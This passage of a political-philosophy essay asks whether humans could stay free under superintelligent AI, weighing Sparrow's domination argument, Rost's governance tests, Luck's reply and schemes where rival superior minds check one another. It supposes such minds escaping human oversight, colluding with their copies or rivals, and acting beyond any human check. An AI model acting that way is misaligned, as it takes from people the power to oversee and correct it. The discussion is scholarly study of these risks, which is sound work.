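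Sparrow considers whether designers could solve this by making the mind permanently friendly. He thinks humans would still be at its mercy if it could harm them should it ever want to. It would have to be incapable of wanting to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a mind or that it would really be an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be risky, because it might have a mistaken idea of what is good for people and never correct it.

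He also borrows Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superior mind would have good reason to flatter it, just as dogs try to please the people who feed them.

None of the three statuses passes Sparrow's test, since humans could not enforce any of them. Citizenship would come closest, because it would let humans vote, sue and challenge laws whose reasons they could not understand, but this would work only as long as superior minds chose to obey the results.

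Adding more safeguards might not help much. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests an imaginary superintelligent authority with limited powers against six requirements that political theorists and AI researchers place on those who govern, and finds that it fails four. He thinks better institutions could probably fix two of the failures, by keeping the authority within its limits and making the arrangement resilient. But citizens also cannot follow the authority's reasons or escape its domination, and Rost thinks these two failures call for new political theory because they come from the gap in ability itself. He also finds that safeguards which normally work independently would fail together, because they all rely on humans being able to oversee the authority. If no judge, auditor or voter could tell what a superior mind had done, courts, audits and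 elections would all miss the same abuse.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist, since God would have power that no human could check. Luck adds that an agent can be incapable of some desires, since most people could not want to torture a child for fun. This second point is convincing, and it removes one of Sparrow's reasons for doubting that a mind could be reliably kind. The comparison with God is less helpful, because Luck's God is good by definition, whereas people would have to judge a superior mind's goodness from its behavior. At most, the comparison suggests that some kinds of unfreedom might be worth accepting, and Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which humans should agree to become an AI's pets.

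A better reply starts from how weak people can be free today. A frail man could not fight off his strong neighbor, but the neighbor does not dominate him, because the man has a right to call the police, who are strong enough to protect him. Humans might be free in a similar way if several superior minds would each stop the others from breaking the terms, and if humans could bring a case to make them act. Thompson's competition between superintelligences would also help, since people could leave a bad one for a better one.

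This would work only if the minds were independent. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI with the same goals might act as a single decision-maker, and Thompson mentions that rival superintelligences might collude. Sparrow could also object that superior minds as a group would still be humanity's masters. In a country where only men could vote, become judges or join the police, a woman was safer if those men punished violent husbands, but she was not free. Having several superior minds would likewise make domination less dangerous without ending it.

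By this standard, Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposals would not free animals from domination either, because humans could always take back what they had granted. A cow would still be much better off with a say in how she lives, so this is no reason to deny her one. It also doesn't show that humans should refuse good terms from superior minds that already existed. Sparrow concludes that people should reconsider AI research if it might really produce such minds. Humans can still make that choice, whereas animals never had a say in whether humans would come to exist.
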